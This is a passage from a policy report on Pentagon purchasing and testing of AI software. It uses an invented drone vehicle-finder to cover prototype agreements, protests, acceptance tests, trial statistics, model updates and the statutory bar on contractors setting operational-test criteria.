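GAO found that the department committed over $18 billion through prototype and production agreements in fiscal 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016. More than $16 billion of the 2024 total was for prototypes. The department doesn't appear to publish a figure for AI alone.

Information technology is the closest available category to AI. GovWin's *Trends in Defense Spending on Other Transaction Agreements* puts spending on it at $4.4 billion in fiscal 2023 and slightly less in 2024, while the number of awards rose from 1,937 to 2,400. These figures give only a rough idea of the scale, because much of the software in this category has nothing to do with AI and the category probably leaves out AI inside drones and missiles.

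The 2025 order did not cause an immediate surge in the use of these agreements. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* counted 2,069 awards and modifications in the first full quarter after the order, up from 1,979 a year earlier. Spending on information technology stayed steady through fiscal 2025, according to GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026). The department was already using these agreements heavily, and AI projects such as MYSTIC DEPOT still use them.

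### What counts as success

Section 4022(f) of the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* sets two conditions for awarding a production contract without a new competition. The department must have used competitive procedures to choose the companies for the prototype, and those companies must have "successfully completed" the project, a phrase the statute doesn't define.

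According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a 2018 Pentagon memo requires an official to find that the prototype met the project's key technical goals, satisfied the success metrics in the agreement, or produced "a particularly favorable or unexpected result" that justifies production. Inside Defense reported that the memo followed a successful protest against a production agreement.

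An official needs only one of these findings to declare success. Suppose the vehicle finder's agreement sets a metric of 85 percent recall and one key technical goal, that the software run on the drone's own computer. If the software runs there but finds only 78 percent of vehicles, the official could still declare success because it met the goal, even though it missed the metric.

The memo requires every agreement to state the conditions for success, but the metrics may be subjective, and the office may change them between phases or declare success before the project ends. The guide recommends having clear criteria before choosing a prototype for production, but only as a best practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) suggests that Congress consider making it mandatory.

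During a later rulemaking, a commenter asked for clearer guidance on successful completion. The Department of Defense's final rule (2022) made the official in charge of the prototype agreement responsible for confirming to the contracting officer that the project had met the conditions for a production contract. That official knows the project best but may have spent a year trying to make it work.

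The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset. Hardware and software problems delayed the headset, and the Army later reduced the award. By April 2025, the Army had committed about $1.4 billion. For production awards above $100 million, a senior official must find that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify Congress. The official doesn't have to consider whether the success criteria matched what soldiers needed.

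### Two prototypes that reached production

The Pentagon's guide describes two projects that reached production. One produced an unmanned aircraft and the other bought software through a commercial solutions opening, but neither bought an AI model.

The department's first prototype agreement was for Global Hawk, a high-altitude drone. In 1994 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gave companies a two-page description of what it wanted. The drone had to reach 60,000 feet, stay up for 24 hours and cost no more than $10 million, and companies could make their own trade-offs within those limits. Five began the work. DARPA planned to keep two for the second phase, but a tight budget left only one. The final production specifications came in 2000 and 2001, when no competitor remained. The guide counts the project as a success because it took about seven years, while comparable aircraft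 typically took two decades or more.

The vendor can't easily influence how altitude, endurance and price are measured, which makes them good criteria in that respect. Recall is easier to influence because it depends on who picks the video.

The software project was for the Air Force's air operations centers, which plan and direct air missions. In an early trial, an application replaced the whiteboard used to schedule refueling flights and saved about $200,000 of fuel a day. The Defense Innovation Unit then published a problem statement without a detailed specification. Companies proposed different approaches, and the winning proposal relied on a particular method of building software. The Air Force declared success after using that method to develop and deploy four applications. In May 2018, it awarded a production agreement to extend the method and its software platform to more teams.

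The Air Force wanted working software and got it, so this isn't necessarily capture. But it measured success by the four applications the winner's method had produced. The fuel savings from the refueling application are a better measure of mission performance, because a rival with a different method could have tried to beat them.

For newer AI projects, outsiders may struggle to make even this comparison. Companies can keep the proposals and technical information they submit for these agreements exempt from public-records requests for five years, so a researcher checking whether a success metric came from the vendor's proposal might have to wait until the product is obsolete.

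### Which conflict rules remain

The conflict-of-interest rules in FAR subpart 9.5 don't apply to prototype agreements. If the Air Force bought its vehicle finder this way, Tarn Analytics, the invented company that wrote the test, could compete to supply the model unless a clause in its earlier contract prohibited it.

Ethics law still applies. The statute treats a prototype agreement as a procurement under the Procurement Integrity Act, which restricts leaks of bid information and job talks between officials and bidders. An engineer who applied for a job with a bidder while drafting the criteria for a prototype agreement, as in the Navy's jammer purchase, would probably have the same duties as in an ordinary purchase. But a firm that honestly writes a test around its own product doesn't break the act.

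If a program follows one of the Pentagon's standard acquisition pathways, that pathway's policies apply whether the office uses a contract or a prototype agreement. GAO can also normally examine the records of agreements worth more than $5 million, but the statute exempts companies that gave the government no audit access under other agreements in the previous year. This exemption probably covers many of the newcomers the department hopes to attract.

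Any other protection has to be written into the agreement. The guide tells officials not to simply copy old agreements or templates. This is sensible for unusual projects, but it means the agreement won't include a standard conflict clause unless someone thinks to add one.

Even when GAO considers an alleged conflict of interest, it may find that the relevant competition is already over. PubK's *GAO Says There's No OCIs If There's No Competition* describes a protest by ViiMed. After a commercial solutions opening, ViiMed had been developing a prototype for the Defense Health Agency alongside Peraton. The agency dropped ViiMed and told Peraton to work with ViiMed's former subcontractor. GAO found no conflict because the two companies were no longer competing for a contract. By the same reasoning, a vendor that helps write its success metrics after winning a prototype agreement isn't competing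 with anyone, although meeting those metrics may win it the production contract.

### Who can hear a challenge

GAO generally can't review who wins a prototype agreement or how an agency judged the proposals. If a company protests before the award, GAO can decide whether the agency was entitled to use such an agreement. LaChance's *You May Think You Have a Moral Obligation to Protest OTA Award* describes a company that accused the winner of a NASA agreement of misrepresentation, but GAO dismissed the protest because the agreement wasn't a contract. There may be exceptions, since the Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 decision in which GAO claimed authority over certain multi-phase awards that work like the elimination rounds of an ordinary competition.

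If the Air Force had bought its small diameter bomb through prototype agreements, GAO would probably have had no power to hear Lockheed's complaint about the deleted requirement.

The Court of Federal Claims has gone further, but its judges disagree about how far. By law it can hear alleged violations "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement". In *Independent Rough Terrain Center* (2024), a judge took the case despite the agreement's label because the government was in fact buying specific products (Holland & Knight, 2025).

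*Raytheon* concerned a weapon to intercept hypersonic missiles. Raytheon and one other company were developing prototypes until September 2024, when the Missile Defense Agency decided to continue with only the other company. Raytheon alleged that the agency had used unstated criteria, according to PubK's *COFC Attempts to “Break the Sisyphean Cycle” of Its Jurisdiction*. In February 2025 Judge Bonilla ruled that the Court of Federal Claims could hear the case and called the court the "de facto forum" for such disputes.

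Three months later another judge took a narrower view. The Army wanted software to replace five of its business systems and ran a seven-step contest in which it eliminated companies as they built prototypes. By March 2024 only Telesto and Accenture remained. The Army then revised the criteria for the next step, citing a lack of money, and later chose Accenture to continue alone. Telesto alleged that the revisions had relaxed the criteria to Accenture's benefit. It also alleged that Accenture, in an earlier demonstration, had faked a live connection between its new interface and the core software.

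In *Telesto Group, LLC v. United States* (2025), Judge Hertling ruled that the court could review an agency's initial decision to use a prototype agreement, and could review the project again once the agency decided to buy the result. Between those two points, he wrote, there is "an effective jurisdictional blackout" on how the agency runs the prototype phase. He still considered whether the Army had followed its published ground rules, and he also rejected all of Telesto's claims on the merits in case he was wrong about the court's authority.

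His reasons on the merits matter more for anyone drafting criteria. He didn't decide whether Accenture had faked the connection, because the criteria for that demonstration didn't mention it. It "makes no difference, as the Army was not looking for it", he wrote. In his view, the revisions applied equally to both companies, and it didn't matter if one of them needed the easier criteria more. He also reasoned that Telesto should have objected to the Army when the criteria were revised, even though it couldn't know then whether any court would hear its complaint.

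Suppose two companies are building software to find vehicles for the Air Force, which drops forests from the test halfway through. The change applies to both companies, but it helps the one whose software can't find vehicles under trees. Under Hertling's reasoning, the other company would probably lose a challenge to the change, and if it waited to see who won the competition before complaining, it would lose for that reason too.

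The decision doesn't bind other judges, and Hertling acknowledged that it departs from earlier rulings, including *Raytheon*, according to WilmerHale's *The Telesto Decision* (2025). He asked Congress and the Federal Circuit appeals court for guidance, but the Federal Circuit doesn't appear to have settled the question. Hertling thought that ordinary district courts could hear disputes over agreements that involve no procurement, but a company can't rely on that. *Pratt's Government Contracting Law Report* (2025) describes a helicopter maker that went to a district court in Arizona after GAO turned it away. The district court said the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

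### Is the trade worth it?

Supporters of prototype agreements say they are faster, attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, and let the military try real products early.

Prototype agreements save time, but sometimes only a modest amount. Space Force officials told GAO that a prototype agreement for missile-warning software had cut two to three months from a selection they expected to take five. The air operations center award took 129 days from receipt of the proposal. The office may save more time later because it can skip the competition for production, but that competition would normally give a rival a chance to show that its product is better.

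The evidence on new companies is weaker. About 94 percent of the money went to agreements in which a nontraditional contractor played a significant part, but GAO found that the department doesn't know how much of it those contractors received. Traditional defense firms are among the largest recipients. Still, an AI company with no government accounting system might well refuse an ordinary contract, which would leave the Air Force with fewer products to choose from.

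The best argument for prototype agreements, particularly for AI, is that they allow early trials. An afternoon of use by real analysts may reveal failures that nobody would have thought to cover in a specification. Trials can also stop a bad purchase. The Army used a prototype agreement to develop a longer-range howitzer, found that the new gun couldn't withstand repeated firing, and canceled the project before production.

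The howitzer's failure was hard to miss, but a trial over open ground wouldn't reveal that a vehicle finder fails under trees. The department also can't easily learn from experience which success criteria worked. Its report for fiscal 2023 listed 48 standard production contracts that followed from prototype agreements, but GAO found that only seven of them were such contracts.

Program offices seem to want more protection once they start buying in quantity. Ten of the 18 weapon projects GAO examined planned to switch to standard contracts without using the shortcut to production, and only two planned to use it. Officials said standard contracts gave them more insight into costs and reduced the risk of overpaying. GAO didn't choose the projects to be representative, and software offices may decide differently because the shortcut suits products that are cheap to copy.

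The loss of outside checks is therefore a serious drawback, but not a reason to give up prototype agreements. The office can write some of the missing checks into the agreement, which should take much less time than running an ordinary competition.

| Term in the agreement | What it guards against | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria fixed before award | Setting the pass mark at whatever the prototype achieved | The office may not yet know what is feasible |
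| A test set that the government holds | A vendor that picks easy video or trains on the test | Someone has to collect and label the video |
| An evaluator with no stake in the result | A verdict from the vendor, or from the office that backed it | Small offices may have to borrow testers |
| A written conflict disclosure | Hidden ties between vendor, test writer and evaluator | It helps only if an official acts on it |

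Fixing the criteria before award is the hardest of these, because prototypes are built to find out what is possible. The office can fix the operating conditions and scoring method at the start, then set the threshold before anyone scores the final version. The agreement should also say that the office will award production only if the prototype meets the success metrics, so that the office can't justify the award with a vaguer technical goal or an unexpected good result.

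The disclosure should cover the vendor, its affiliates and anyone who helped write the metrics or will judge the results. For the vehicle finder, it would show that Tarn Range, which is offering to test the prototype, is the sister company of the firm that built it.

The office can also bring back some competition before the production award, because the statute permits an award without competition but doesn't require it. Before signing, the Air Force could invite the companies that lost at the pitch stage to run their current software on the same hidden video. Such a retest would be expensive for howitzers, but for vehicle-finding software it might take a few days. If a rival finds 92 percent of the vehicles and the prototype finds 86, the Air Force can still hold a competition for the production contract.

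## Acceptance tests and updates after delivery

However the Air Force chooses its vehicle finder, an official eventually has to sign for it, a step known in purchasing rules as acceptance. After acceptance, the government owns the product, owes the money and can return the product only on limited grounds. The acceptance test is therefore the Air Force's last good chance to make the vendor meet the criteria at the vendor's expense.

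### What acceptance changes

Under Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, on quality assurance, acceptance is the government's acknowledgment that a product conforms to the contract. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* has required defense contracting officers to use this text since February 1, 2026. The contracting officer decides whether to accept the product or assigns that decision to another office, whose acceptance then binds the government. In a prototype agreement, the two sides negotiate their own terms.

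The government is in a stronger position before acceptance than after. Before acceptance, the contracting officer should reject anything that doesn't conform "in all respects" to the contract, and the vendor normally has to correct it for free. After acceptance, the officer can generally hold the vendor responsible only under a warranty, or for a latent defect (one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would have missed), fraud, or a mistake gross enough to amount to fraud.

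Contracts for commercial products use a different standard clause. An early version, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Items* (2002), required the government to use its rights within a reasonable time after it discovered, or should have discovered, a defect. According to a summary of the codified clause by SamSearch (2026), a contracting information service, the government must also act before the item materially changes, unless the defect caused the change.

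None of these remedies helps if the criteria left something out. In its warranty rules, the Department of War defines a defect as a failure to comply with the contract. If the contract requires only that software find 85 percent of vehicles in video of open ground, software that does so has no defect under this definition, even if it finds only 60 percent of vehicles under trees.

An acceptance test that covers too few conditions can also weaken a program office's claim against a vendor, even when the contract supports that claim. Suppose the contract requires 85 percent recall at dusk, but the office tests only at noon. If analysts later find that the software fails at dusk, the vendor can argue that a reasonable inspection would have included dusk, so the defect wasn't latent. The office may then have no remedy, even though a few hours of dusk video could have revealed the breach before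 acceptance.

If a warranty has expired and no other remedy remains, Pentagon rules require the officer to notify the vendor in writing and ask for a free repair, which the vendor may refuse.

Warranties are optional, and officers have to weigh their cost against their benefit. Among other factors, they must consider how hard defects are to detect before acceptance, and that difficulty is a good argument for a warranty on an AI model. For the vehicle finder, the vendor could promise that recall will stay at or above 85 percent on the government's test video for a year, and that it will fix the software or refund part of the price if recall falls below that level.

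The office also has to test quickly. Under Part 46, a late rejection counts as acceptance in some cases, so a program office might accept the software by default while it is still labeling its test video. The contract should therefore give testers a fixed period, such as 60 days, and state that silence during that period isn't acceptance.

### Accepting a product that falls short

The Air Force might still want a vehicle finder that falls short of its recall target, for example if the software reaches 81 percent instead of 85 and a unit needs it now. The program office could amend the specification to 81 percent, in which case the vendor would have delivered everything it promised. Or it could use the Part 46 procedure for accepting a product that doesn't conform.

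For a serious shortfall, that procedure requires the contracting officer to consider technical advice that the product is safe and will do its job, information about the shortfall, and a recommendation with reasons. The office responsible for the technical requirements must agree, and the government must get a lower price or something else of value. If acceptance is conditional, the vendor must fix the problem by a set date, and the officer should generally withhold at least enough money to cover the repair.

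This is much better for the analysts than amending the specification, because the 85 percent requirement stays in place and the vendor has a financial reason to meet it. But the procedure is strict only for "major" and "critical" shortfalls. The contract administration office can normally accept a minor one on its own, often without a price reduction. The command should decide whether a shortfall of four percentage points in recall is minor, since its analysts will rely on the software.

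### When the vendor's test decides

For commercial products, the government normally relies on the vendor to test the product before offering it for acceptance. Under the codified FAR's *12.208 Contract quality assurance*, contracts "shall rely" on the vendor's existing quality system unless buyers in that market customarily inspect the product while the vendor is making it.

The overhaul left two versions of this rule. Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul* text still requires reliance on the vendor's system. Part 12, which covers commercial purchases, now has slightly weaker wording, directing officers to let vendors use their own systems "to the maximum extent practicable". Part 12 prevails if the two conflict, so an officer may have slightly more freedom than before to involve government testers early.

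However, the overhaul also removed a useful safeguard. The codified *12.402 Acceptance* (2026) says that the standard acceptance terms assume the government will rely on the vendor's assurances, and that this generally suits simple products. For complex products or critical uses, it required officers to add other inspection procedures. The overhauled Part 12 has no such instruction, and its section 12.402 now gives advice on very small purchases.

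Under Part 46, a product is complex if some of its qualities aren't visible in the finished item. An AI model clearly qualifies, because nobody can tell how it performs in rain by looking at the model file. For complex or critical items, Part 46 requires higher-level quality standards, such as ISO 9001. These can show that a company manages its work carefully, but the company can still train a model on the wrong video.

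Officers can still adapt the standard clause to customary commercial practice, but a less usual test may need a more senior official's approval. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys much of the military's spare parts and fuel, interpreted customary practice broadly in a 2016 version of its *Special Requirements for the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services*. For complex or critical items, market research only had to show that the industry at least sometimes used such inspections. A program office could apply similar reasoning to AI by documenting that companies often run a trial on their own data before they buy.

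The rules on reliance apply to testing before the vendor offers the product and don't require the government to accept the vendor's results. Under Part 46, no contract may prevent the government from inspecting what it buys, so the Air Force can run its own acceptance test even on a commercial product.

Offices may still skip that test for practical reasons. A small office may face a deadline with no labeled video or spare testers, while the vendor already has a report showing 91 percent recall. Part 46 also lets officers accept a product on the vendor's signed certificate if a defect would cause only small losses, or if the vendor's record suggests that the product will be acceptable and that the vendor would fix any fault without a dispute.

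Relying on vendors makes more sense for office laptops than for a vehicle finder. A manufacturer sells the same laptop to thousands of customers, many of whom would notice a bad batch, and it can replace a broken one the next day. A vehicle finder may have only a few customers, and its vendor might need months to collect new video and retrain the model. The vendor may also never have tested the model in the conditions the unit will face.

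The program office can accept the vendor's tests for installation, speed and file formats, and test recall itself in the conditions that matter most to the command. If the vendor reports 91 percent recall, for example, and government testers find 84 percent on their own sample, they should investigate the difference before anyone accepts the system.

These rules may change again soon. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the formal proposals have gone further than the overhaul text agencies use now. The September 2026 proposals cover Part 12 but not Part 46, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

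### How many trials are enough

Even when the government runs the acceptance test, the vendor may draft the procedure, including the number of trials. That number largely determines how strict the test is, though it can look like a scheduling detail.

Suppose the specification says the vehicle finder must freeze on fewer than 1 percent of flights, and the vendor proposes 30 test flights. Software that completes all 30 without freezing may still not meet the specification. If it freezes on 5 percent of flights, five times the limit, it has a probability of 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent, of completing all 30, and the office would then accept it.

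If the software doesn't freeze in 30 test flights, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that it freezes on fewer than about 9.5 percent of flights. They find this limit by solving (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate at which 30 clean flights would happen only 5 percent of the time.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, testers need at least 299 flights with no failures. Software with a 1 percent failure rate has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing *n* flights without a failure, and 299 is the smallest *n* for which that chance is no more than 5 percent.

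| Trials | Failures allowed | Failure rate that a pass rules out, with 95% confidence | Chance that a product failing 5% of the time passes | Chance that a product failing 0.1% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% or more | 21% | 97% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% or more | 0.6% | 90% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% or more | Almost none | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% or more | Almost none | 92% |

The last column shows why a vendor might reasonably object to 299 trials with no failures allowed. A product that fails once in a thousand flights fails a tenth as often as the specification allows, but it would have a 26 percent chance of failing the test. If testers run 473 trials and allow one failure, they get the same assurance and reject this product only 8 percent of the time. The command can also accept a lower confidence level of 80 percent, which requires 161 trials with no failures.

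These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If testers cut 300 clips from ten flights, and all the clips from a flight tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have only about ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent. A vendor could truthfully report 300 successful runs whether the clips came from ten flights or 300, so the procedure should specify the number of flights, dates and locations as well as the number of clips.

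Allowing repeated attempts also weakens the test. Part 46 normally lets a vendor correct a rejected product and offer it again. If software that freezes on 5 percent of flights gets three attempts at the 30-flight test, and the vendor's corrections do not fix the problem, it has about a 52 percent chance of passing at least once. The program office can require an explanation of each failure and a longer test after each rejection. Under the standard clause for fixed-price supplies, it can also charge the vendor for retests after a rejection.

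Flying 299 times to test one piece of software would be very expensive. The office could instead replay recordings from 299 different flights on the drone's own computer, which should reveal most freezes but might miss those caused by heat or vibration. It could also accept the software after a shorter test and withhold part of the payment until the unit has completed enough ordinary flights. Either plan is better than treating 30 flights as proof that the software meets the 1 percent requirement.

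Under Part 46, the office responsible for the technical requirements prescribes the tests. A vendor can recommend alternatives, but that office has to approve them. An engineer who approves "30 representative flights" should therefore calculate what level of performance those flights can demonstrate, and tell the command if that level is far below the specification.

### The Army's headset and user acceptance

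An acceptance test can include many trials without measuring whether anyone wants to use the product. The best-documented example is the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), an augmented-reality headset that the Army ordered from Microsoft. TechSpot's *DoD agency warns $22 billion Army/Microsoft HoloLens deal could be waste* describes a display that combines images from night-vision and thermal sensors, with some machine learning for training exercises, so IVAS is not chiefly an AI system.

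The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) examined whether the Army was managing the program to meet soldiers' needs. A core metric was "user acceptance", meaning soldiers' willingness to use the headset, which is separate from legal acceptance. Army testers surveyed soldiers during operational tests and used the answers to improve the design.

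But the program had not defined a minimum level of user acceptance. Soldiers' complaints could lead to a redesign, but no survey result counted as a fail. The auditors warned that buying the headset without user acceptance could waste up to $21.88 billion, Breaking Defense reported. That worst-case figure was the maximum value of the whole agreement.

The auditors recommended an Army-wide policy requiring programs to define measures of user acceptance. Douglas Bush, who ran Army purchasing, replied that a policy on measuring user acceptance already existed, according to Army Times (2022). The auditors had found none for IVAS or similar programs. Even if Bush was right, a general policy on measurement wouldn't have set a limit on how many soldiers could be dissatisfied with the system.

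The Army avoided the worst case, having committed only about 6 percent of the maximum by April 2025. Microsoft handed the program over to Anduril that year, and the Army began paying for prototypes of a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command. A minimum score for user acceptance might not have saved the headset, which had technical problems, but it could have given the Army an earlier and clearer reason to stop or redesign the program.

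The lesson applies well to the vehicle finder, because analysts can ignore its marks or turn it off. The command could require that at least 24 of 30 analysts keep the software running on the last day of a two-week trial, when they are free to switch it off. That would measure what they do as well as what they say in a survey. The command should set the required number before the trial.

### When a new version arrives

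The office tests one version of a model, but the vendor may soon replace it. An update can leave the overall score unchanged and still make the software much worse for a unit that flies mostly at dusk. Suppose a test has 800 vehicles in daylight and 200 at dusk. The old version finds 700 in daylight and 160 at dusk, and the new one finds 740 in daylight and 120 at dusk. Both find 860 of 1,000, or 86 percent, but recall at dusk drops from 80 to 60 percent.

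The safest response is to repeat the full acceptance test for every version. But if the test takes five weeks and the vendor releases a version every month, the testers will never catch up. Five weeks would also exceed the department's 30-day target for new public models. Delay is risky too, because an update may fix a security flaw or a failure that analysts are already struggling with.

A cheaper option is a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that testers run on each version to check whether anything has become worse. It needs fewer cases than testing each version on different vehicles, because testers can compare the two versions' results on each vehicle. Suppose the old version finds 870 of 1,000 vehicles and the new one finds 840, including 20 that the old one missed, but misses 50 that the old one found. If the versions were equally good, the 70 disagreements should split about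 evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. If testers instead used a different set of 1,000 vehicles for each version, a three-point gap would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

A regression suite only covers problems that somebody thought to include, so it can't show how a new version handles a camouflage net that the enemy began using last month. The vendor can also gradually adapt its model to the suite, so testers have to keep the cases secret, like any held-out test set, and regularly replace some of them. Testers can compare versions vehicle by vehicle on the new cases only if the government has kept a working copy of the old version.

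The cheapest option is attestation, in which the vendor states in writing what changed and that performance has not declined. This may be enough for cosmetic changes, such as a new menu color. But if the vendor decides which changes are minor, it also controls what the government will test.

Testers can easily check part of an attestation by computing a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. If the hash matches, the vendor hasn't retrained or replaced the model. The product as a whole may still behave differently, since a change in how the software shrinks each video frame could make small vehicles disappear before the frame reaches the model.

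| Method | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest | A new camera, mission or model design | May take longer than the time between updates |
| Regression suite, plus some new video | A retrained model or changed video processing | Misses conditions that nobody included |
| Attestation, plus a hash and a short automated test | Changes to menus, documents or security settings | Depends on the vendor's description of the change |

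The program office can combine the three, as long as a government tester decides which one each update needs. For an urgent security fix, the unit could install the update after a short test while the full suite runs, and return to the old version if a problem appears. The total loss in performance across a series of small updates also needs a limit. If each version is allowed to lose half a percentage point of recall, recall can drop from 88 to 82 percent in twelve updates. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one the government originally accepted, as well as with the previous one.

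The commercial clause requires the government to act before an item materially changes, so a vendor might argue that the Air Force lost its right to complain about the old version when it installed an update. It's unclear how a court would apply that wording to software. The contract can avoid the dispute by treating every update as a new delivery with its own acceptance test, and by stating that the government keeps its earlier claims when it installs one.

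### The contract rights that testers need

Testers can do very little of this without the vendor's cooperation, and the program office has the most power to secure it before it awards the contract. Under Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, the government generally buys commercial software under the license the vendor offers to the public. The government shouldn't normally demand technical information that other customers don't get, and it has only the rights in the license. But the license must satisfy the government's needs, and the two sides can agree on additional rights. The office should therefore list the ability to test as one of its needs in the solicitation.

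The government first needs access to specific versions of the model. If the software runs on the government's own computers, the contract should let the government keep and rerun every version it has accepted. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor should label each version, not replace it without notice, and keep the old one available for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. Vendors may charge for this because running an old model ties up computers, but without the old version, testers can't tell whether a decline in performance comes from the model or from harder missions.

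For each mark, the software should also log the time, the video frame, the model version and its confidence that it has found a vehicle. If analysts begin to miss trucks, testers can then see whether the software stopped marking them or the analysts stopped paying attention. The government should control these logs, because a vendor that holds the only copy can choose which failures to share.

The contract should settle who may use the test data and results. The government needs to be able to share results with other military offices so that the next buyer can build on them, but the vendor has a fair claim to protection for its trade secrets. The government also has to stop the vendor from training on the test video. Testers can usually give the vendor recall figures for each condition without handing over the clips.

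Vendors should give notice of changes early enough for the testers to act on it. A clause might require 30 days' notice of a retrained model, with a description of the new training data and the vendor's own results for each operating condition. Emergency fixes could be installed sooner, as long as the vendor sends the same information within a few days.

The program office should look for license terms that restrict benchmarking. Some software companies have long prohibited customers from publishing performance tests without permission. Part 46 forbids contracts that prevent government inspection, which should protect the acceptance test. It's less clear that it would protect a comparison with a rival's product a year later, or the sharing of results with another service, so the contract should explicitly permit both.

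The closest thing to a standard federal clause on these matters is still a proposal. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing schedules that many agencies use, released a draft clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) reports that the draft covered changes to products and performance standards and would have overridden conflicting commercial license terms. Such a clause could have greatly reduced the negotiation required of program offices.

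GSA revised the draft in June. The new version is about protecting data in large language models, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), so it wouldn't help the office buying a vehicle finder. GSA does not appear to have finalized it.

Program offices therefore have to write most of these terms themselves, often without knowing whether another military office has already negotiated a good clause on model updates.

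## Independent operational testing and who may set its criteria

Program offices negotiate acceptance terms directly with vendors, but federal law restricts the vendors' role in operational tests. When analysts try out the vehicle finder on realistic missions, the law bars the company that built it from helping decide what data to collect, how to judge performance or how to evaluate the results.

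### The statutory bar on contractors

Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 1989 as section 2399, restricts who may set the criteria that operational testers use to collect data, assess performance or evaluate the results. A contractor "may not be involved (in any way)" in setting these criteria if it has taken part, or is taking part, in developing, producing or testing a system for a military department, a defense agency or another defense contractor.

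The rule on criteria is stricter than the general conflict-of-interest rules, which let officials accept a mitigation plan or grant a waiver. Section 4171 has no waiver for the rule on criteria. It does have one for a separate rule, which stops the test office from hiring a system's contractors as advisers on testing it. The office's director can waive that rule by finding in writing that enough has been done to keep the adviser impartial, and the Pentagon's inspector general reviews each waiver.

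The rule on criteria has one exception, which Congress added in 1992. A contractor may help set the criteria if its only involvement with the system was testing it for the federal government. Tarn Range, the invented testing company, could therefore help if it had only tested the vehicle finder for the Air Force, but probably not if it had also labeled video to train the model.

A separate rule bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of a major weapon program, except in jobs they will also do in combat. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) applies the same restriction to systems of any size. The exception makes sense for a technician who will repair a drone's computer in the field. It is riskier for AI, because the contractor's engineers may keep adjusting a model after delivery. If an engineer will retune the software once a month in service but does so every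 night during the test, the system will perform better in the test than the unit can expect in service.

### Which AI purchases fall outside it

Unlike the ban on contractors' employees, the rule on criteria doesn't mention major programs. Read literally, the rule also covers an operational test of something as small as the vehicle finder. A vendor could argue for a narrower reading, because the rest of that subsection is about advisers to the test office, which mainly oversees major programs. The rule's wording seems to favor the broader reading, but its coverage is clear only for major programs.

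The larger gap is that the rule covers only operational tests. Vendors can still influence the requirement, the specification, the benchmark and the acceptance test, subject to the conflict-of-interest rules for each. Many AI purchases never get an operational test. The law defines one as a field test of weapons, equipment or munitions for use in combat, so a chatbot that drafts personnel letters is unlikely to qualify.

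| Purchase | Who approves the operational test plan | Does the bar on contractors setting criteria apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle finder inside a major drone program | The test office | Yes |
| Vehicle finder inside a smaller program on the test office's oversight list | The test office, under department policy | Probably |
| Vehicle finder bought separately and not on the list | The service's own test agency | Probably, if there is an operational test |
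| Office chatbot | Usually nobody, because there is no operational test | No |
| Benchmark or acceptance test for any of these | Not applicable | No |

Even where the rule applies, some companies may escape it. It covers what a contractor has done or is doing, so it doesn't clearly stop a firm from writing the criteria this year and helping develop the system next year. The rule doesn't mention affiliates, so Tarn Range might argue that it can set criteria for its sister company's model. A company that sells the military a model it built for the public could also argue that it didn't develop the model "for" a military department. That argument is weaker if the company has adapted the model for military work.

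### Who writes and approves the plan

Under the department's instruction, the program manager's working group writes the overall test strategy. The group includes users and intelligence staff as well as testers and technical experts. The service's operational test agency then works with the group to write a plan for each test. Each plan must explain what data the testers need and why they need it, where and when they will test, and how any limitations could affect the results.

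The working group and the program manager derive the test scenarios from documents about how the unit will fight. The vendor has no formal part in this, but the program manager may have spent two years defending the product. If the manager thinks forests are a rare case, the test agency has to be ready to disagree. The manager also has a financial reason to prefer a smaller test, because section 4171 requires the program to pay for its own operational testing.

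For programs on its oversight list, the test office must approve the final test plan before the test can begin, and it normally receives the plan at least 30 days ahead. The office must also agree to changes during the test, although the test lead can go ahead with a change if the office's representatives can't be reached in time. If testers lose required data, the test is incomplete unless the office waives the requirement. For programs not on the list, the service's test agency makes these decisions.

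### Deciding which trials count

After the test, someone has to decide which trials count. Testers may rule a trial a "no test" if something other than the system spoiled it, such as a truck driver missing the turn into the test area.

Suppose a convoy drives through the drone's view 200 times, and the vehicle finder fails a trial if the analyst gets no usable alert. The plan allows failures in up to 5 percent of trials, but the software fails in 20, or 10 percent. A review then finds that the video link had dropped out in 12 of the failed trials. The vendor says no software could find a convoy without video. If testers rule those 12 trials "no test", 8 failures remain in 188 trials, or 4.3 percent, and the software passes.

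Whether that ruling is fair depends on why the link dropped out. If a faulty antenna at the test range caused it, the failures reveal little about the product. If links often drop out on real missions, the unit will miss convoys there too, and the failures should count.

A sensible rule for excluding trials can still produce misleading results if testers apply it only to failures. Suppose the link dropped out in 60 trials, and the software produced an alert in 48 of them because it detected the convoy before or after the interruption. If link problems make a trial invalid, testers must exclude those 48 successes as well as the 12 failures.

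| Scoring rule | Failures | Trials counted | Failure rate | Result with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
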